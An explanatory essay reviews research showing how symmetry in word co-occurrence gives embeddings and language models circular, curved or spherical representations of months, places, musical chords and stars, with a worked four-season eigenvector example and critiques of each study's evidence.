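In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive both the circle of months and the map of places from co-occurrence. Their central assumption is *translation symmetry*, which means that how strongly two words co-occur depends only on the distance in time or space between the things they name. April and May should then co-occur about as strongly as October and November.

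Four seasons are enough to show how this produces a circle. Suppose each season has a co-occurrence score of 4 with itself, 2 with each neighbour and 1 with the opposite season (these scores are invented, on an arbitrary scale):

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

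A word-embedding program gives each season a *vector*, or list of numbers. Programs such as word2vec set the vectors so that multiplying the matching numbers of two vectors and adding the products gives roughly the pair's score.

The solution depends on patterns that keep their proportions when multiplied by the table. One of them is (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer and gives the other two seasons zero. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 4 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 3, and the other rows give 0, −3 and 0, so the result is three times the original pattern. Mathematicians call such a pattern an *eigenvector* and the factor, here 3, its *eigenvalue*.

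This table has four of them. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 9, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have 3, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has 1. To get the vectors, we scale each pattern so that its squares add up to 1, then multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue:

| | Eigenvalue 9 | Eigenvalue 3 | Eigenvalue 3 | Eigenvalue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.5 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
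| Spring | 1.5 | 0 | 1.22 | −0.5 |
| Summer | 1.5 | −1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 1.5 | 0 | −1.22 | −0.5 |

For winter and spring, this gives 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2, as required. The first column is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two middle columns have the largest remaining eigenvalue. If we plot them as horizontal and vertical positions, winter is on the right, spring at the top, summer on the left and autumn at the bottom. The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, though the table contained only co-occurrence scores.

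The order comes from the lower score for opposite seasons. If that score were also 2, the eigenvalues would be 10, 2, 2 and 2, and the seasons would sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, all equally far apart.

With twelve months, the same calculation gives sine waves. If $m$ is the month's number, its vector is

$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\;a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\;a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;\dots\right)$$

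The first two numbers complete one cycle a year and form the circle. The next two complete two cycles a year and bend the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp. Each faster wave is smaller than the one before when co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, which Karkada and colleagues found describes real months well.

Historical years don't wrap around as months do, so their vectors form an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can read a date from this curve because the slowest wave runs from one end of the period to the other, which gives a rough timeline. The probe can add faster waves to straighten it. For places, the waves run across a map in two directions.

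### Wikipedia and Gemma

To test the theory on real text, Karkada and colleagues counted how often the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia appeared within 16 words of one another. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often it appears near word $j$, their score is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

which is zero when two words co-occur exactly as often as chance would predict. The scores for pairs of months did depend mainly on how far apart the months were, and the vectors computed from the full table formed the predicted circle. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

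"May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when choosing directions for plotting them. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has a great many articles about them.

These results concern simple word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion weights. Its representations of the months formed a similar circle, which included "May" once the prompt began "The month of the year is". Its representations of years formed a similar curve, but years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, were unusually close together because Gemma processes each digit as a separate token.

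The test on the 48 contiguous US states was looser. The researchers assumed that co-occurrence fell off with distance and chose the rate by eye. They then compared the predicted waves with the largest patterns in the word embeddings, Gemma, and EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that converts whole texts into vectors. They found good agreement but had to leave out Gemma's largest pattern, which mostly picked out states with two-token names, such as West Virginia.

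The resemblance between Gemma's representations and the word embeddings is good evidence that the same statistics could explain both. But Gemma's training data also included calendars, and Gemma could learn from much more than word pairs, so this doesn't show that Gemma formed the circle in the same way.

### Months with no link to one another

In the most informative test, Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. The paper's abstract describes this as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but the researchers edited only the table of scores, not the text. They then computed new word vectors with 1,000 numbers each. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the vectors nearly reproduced the erased scores.

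The edit changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, and the months' scores with other words still contain the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. December and January have similar scores with thousands of words like these, so a program that has to fit the whole table will give the two months similar vectors, even if their score with each other is zero.

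With only 1,000 numbers in each vector, the program fits mainly the largest patterns in the table. The yearly cycle is one of these because so many words follow it, and altering a few entries hardly affects it. If each vector had 25,000 numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, the program could fit the erased scores as well as the others, and the circle should largely disappear.

Karkada and colleagues also recovered the circle from a tiny table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no link between the months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. However, they had chosen the seasonal words partly from the known order of the months, so this test shows that a few words can be enough, but not that a program would find them unaided. The test with the full vocabulary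 doesn't have this problem. Randomly chosen words also helped, but it took more of them to reach the same accuracy.

Deleting the sentences would have been a somewhat different test, because a sentence about snow in December and January also links each month to "snow", and deleting it would remove those links too. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work by Chiang and colleagues that did delete sentences. Word embeddings could still complete analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" when trained without any sentence that contained two of the words involved. Neither experiment retrained a large language model, so they show the circle's robustness only for word embeddings.

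### Calendars and addresses as sources of co-occurrence

Word embeddings can arrange the months in a circle without anyone having written that the months form one, and in this sense the learning is bottom-up. It still depends on a human convention, because people divided the year into twelve named months and agreed to date things by them. No model could learn the circle from nature alone. But the calendar is a convention that people write about, which is different from a document convention that labels part of a text.

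However, counts of word pairs don't separate the two kinds of evidence. A printed calendar, the phrase "from January to March" and a story about a cold winter all raise the same scores. An address such as "Paris, France" names the country, but the table records it as just another pair of neighbouring words. So even if co-occurrence explains an arrangement, labels may still have contributed to it.

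The edited table helps with this problem for months. A list from January to December contributes mostly pairs of months, and the edit erased the scores for those pairs. So the word embeddings could put the months in order without ordered lists. Statements such as "winter lasts from December to February", which link a month to a season, could still have contributed. Such a statement is closer to a label than a ski report is, but both contribute in the same way here.

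None of these studies trained a language model on text without coordinates or ordered lists. Karkada and colleagues came close by accident when they cleaned Wikipedia for their word embeddings. They deleted every number with a decimal point, which would include coordinates such as 48.86, but kept whole numbers, which can also give a latitude in degrees. They did not compare the results with those from uncleaned text.

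A better test would replace all the coordinates in the corpus with those from a mirror-image map. Researchers could then train a probe on some regions and test it on others to see whether the model's map fits the true positions or the false ones.

### How much of the map word associations can explain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how well simple word vectors do on Gurnee and Tegmark's own data. He used the same kind of probe but gave it these vectors instead of the language model's internal numbers. For a name of several words, he averaged the words' vectors. He also tried vectors that stand for a whole Wikipedia article, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different ones. These are his results for 5,984 test places:

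| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude | $R^2$, longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, whole articles | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

The article vectors do as well as Pythia-2.8B on $R^2$, but their typical error is about twice as large, and more than three times as large as Llama-2's. They also have the advantage that each vector is already tied to a particular place, while a language model has to infer which place a name refers to.

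Barenholtz then looked for words whose similarity to place names changed steadily from west to east. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to the names of American universities such as Purdue and Baylor. Together, these similarities show roughly where a place is, although none of the words gives a location.

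The methods mostly reveal which country a place is in, and that alone would be enough to score well. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country would give an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. No method ordered places well within a country, where the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method predicted that continent's places worse than a constant guess.

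These failures are evidence against an accurate world map in either kind of model, but Llama-2 seems to have some geographic detail finer than countries. After Barenholtz removed everything in its internal numbers that identified the country, a new probe still ordered places within countries with a correlation of about 0.55. Some of this detail was also in the simple vectors, but most was not. It could come from richer word associations, text that states where places are, or both.

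### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the theory from distances along a line, a circle or a map to other kinds of symmetry. It represents a symmetry as a *group*, a set of changes that can follow one another and can all be undone, such as the rotations of a sphere. If co-occurrence stays the same under every change in the group, the group determines which shapes the word vectors can take, and the corpus determines the size of each.

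Storan and colleagues' new musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords. Transposing a piece moves every chord by the same amount, and inversion mirrors the notes, which turns major chords into minor ones. They counted neighbouring chords in 371 chorales by Bach and found that a table with both symmetries explained 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence scores. The largest pattern in the resulting vectors was the circle of fifths, in which, for example, C is next to G and G is next to D. Music textbooks print this circle, but the chorales contained only chords, so the pattern could not have come from an explicit statement of it.

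Berdnikov and Liokumovich found 188 stars and constellations arranged on a sphere inside large language models when prompted about closeness in the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed these data and found the finer patterns their theory predicts, the spherical equivalent of faster waves. These patterns appeared in the expected order in five of seven models.

The table shows how well the predicted positions matched the actual ones after the researchers rotated them into alignment. A score of 1 means the two sets point in exactly the same direction.

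| Items | Simple word embeddings | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 0.96 (Wikipedia) | not tested |
| Chords | 0.98 (Bach) | 0.91 (ChordBERT) |
| Celestial objects | 0.55 (four star guides) | 0.92 (Mistral Large 2) |

Only one of these networks, Mistral Large 2, is a large language model, with 123 billion weights. ChordBERT has fewer than 5 million and was trained on chord sequences. For ChordBERT, the researchers also based their predictions on similarities inside the network, because the theory covers only word embeddings. Its score of 0.91 therefore shows that its chords have nearly the expected symmetry, but not that co-occurrence in the training data produced that symmetry.

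The star guides are weaker evidence than the chorales. Shuffling the objects gave an average score of 0.22, so 0.55 is well above chance. But Storan and colleagues started with 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in the text. About one book in 24 would pass their test by luck. Choosing books this way also makes a sphere more likely. In a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long as the four guides, they found no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky, mainly because words for stars and constellations have many other uses.

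They estimate that a corpus with 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides, or about 4 to 8 million tokens, would produce a sphere as clear as Mistral's. A large model could easily have been trained on that much, and could also have been trained on star catalogues, which list each star's position as a pair of coordinates.
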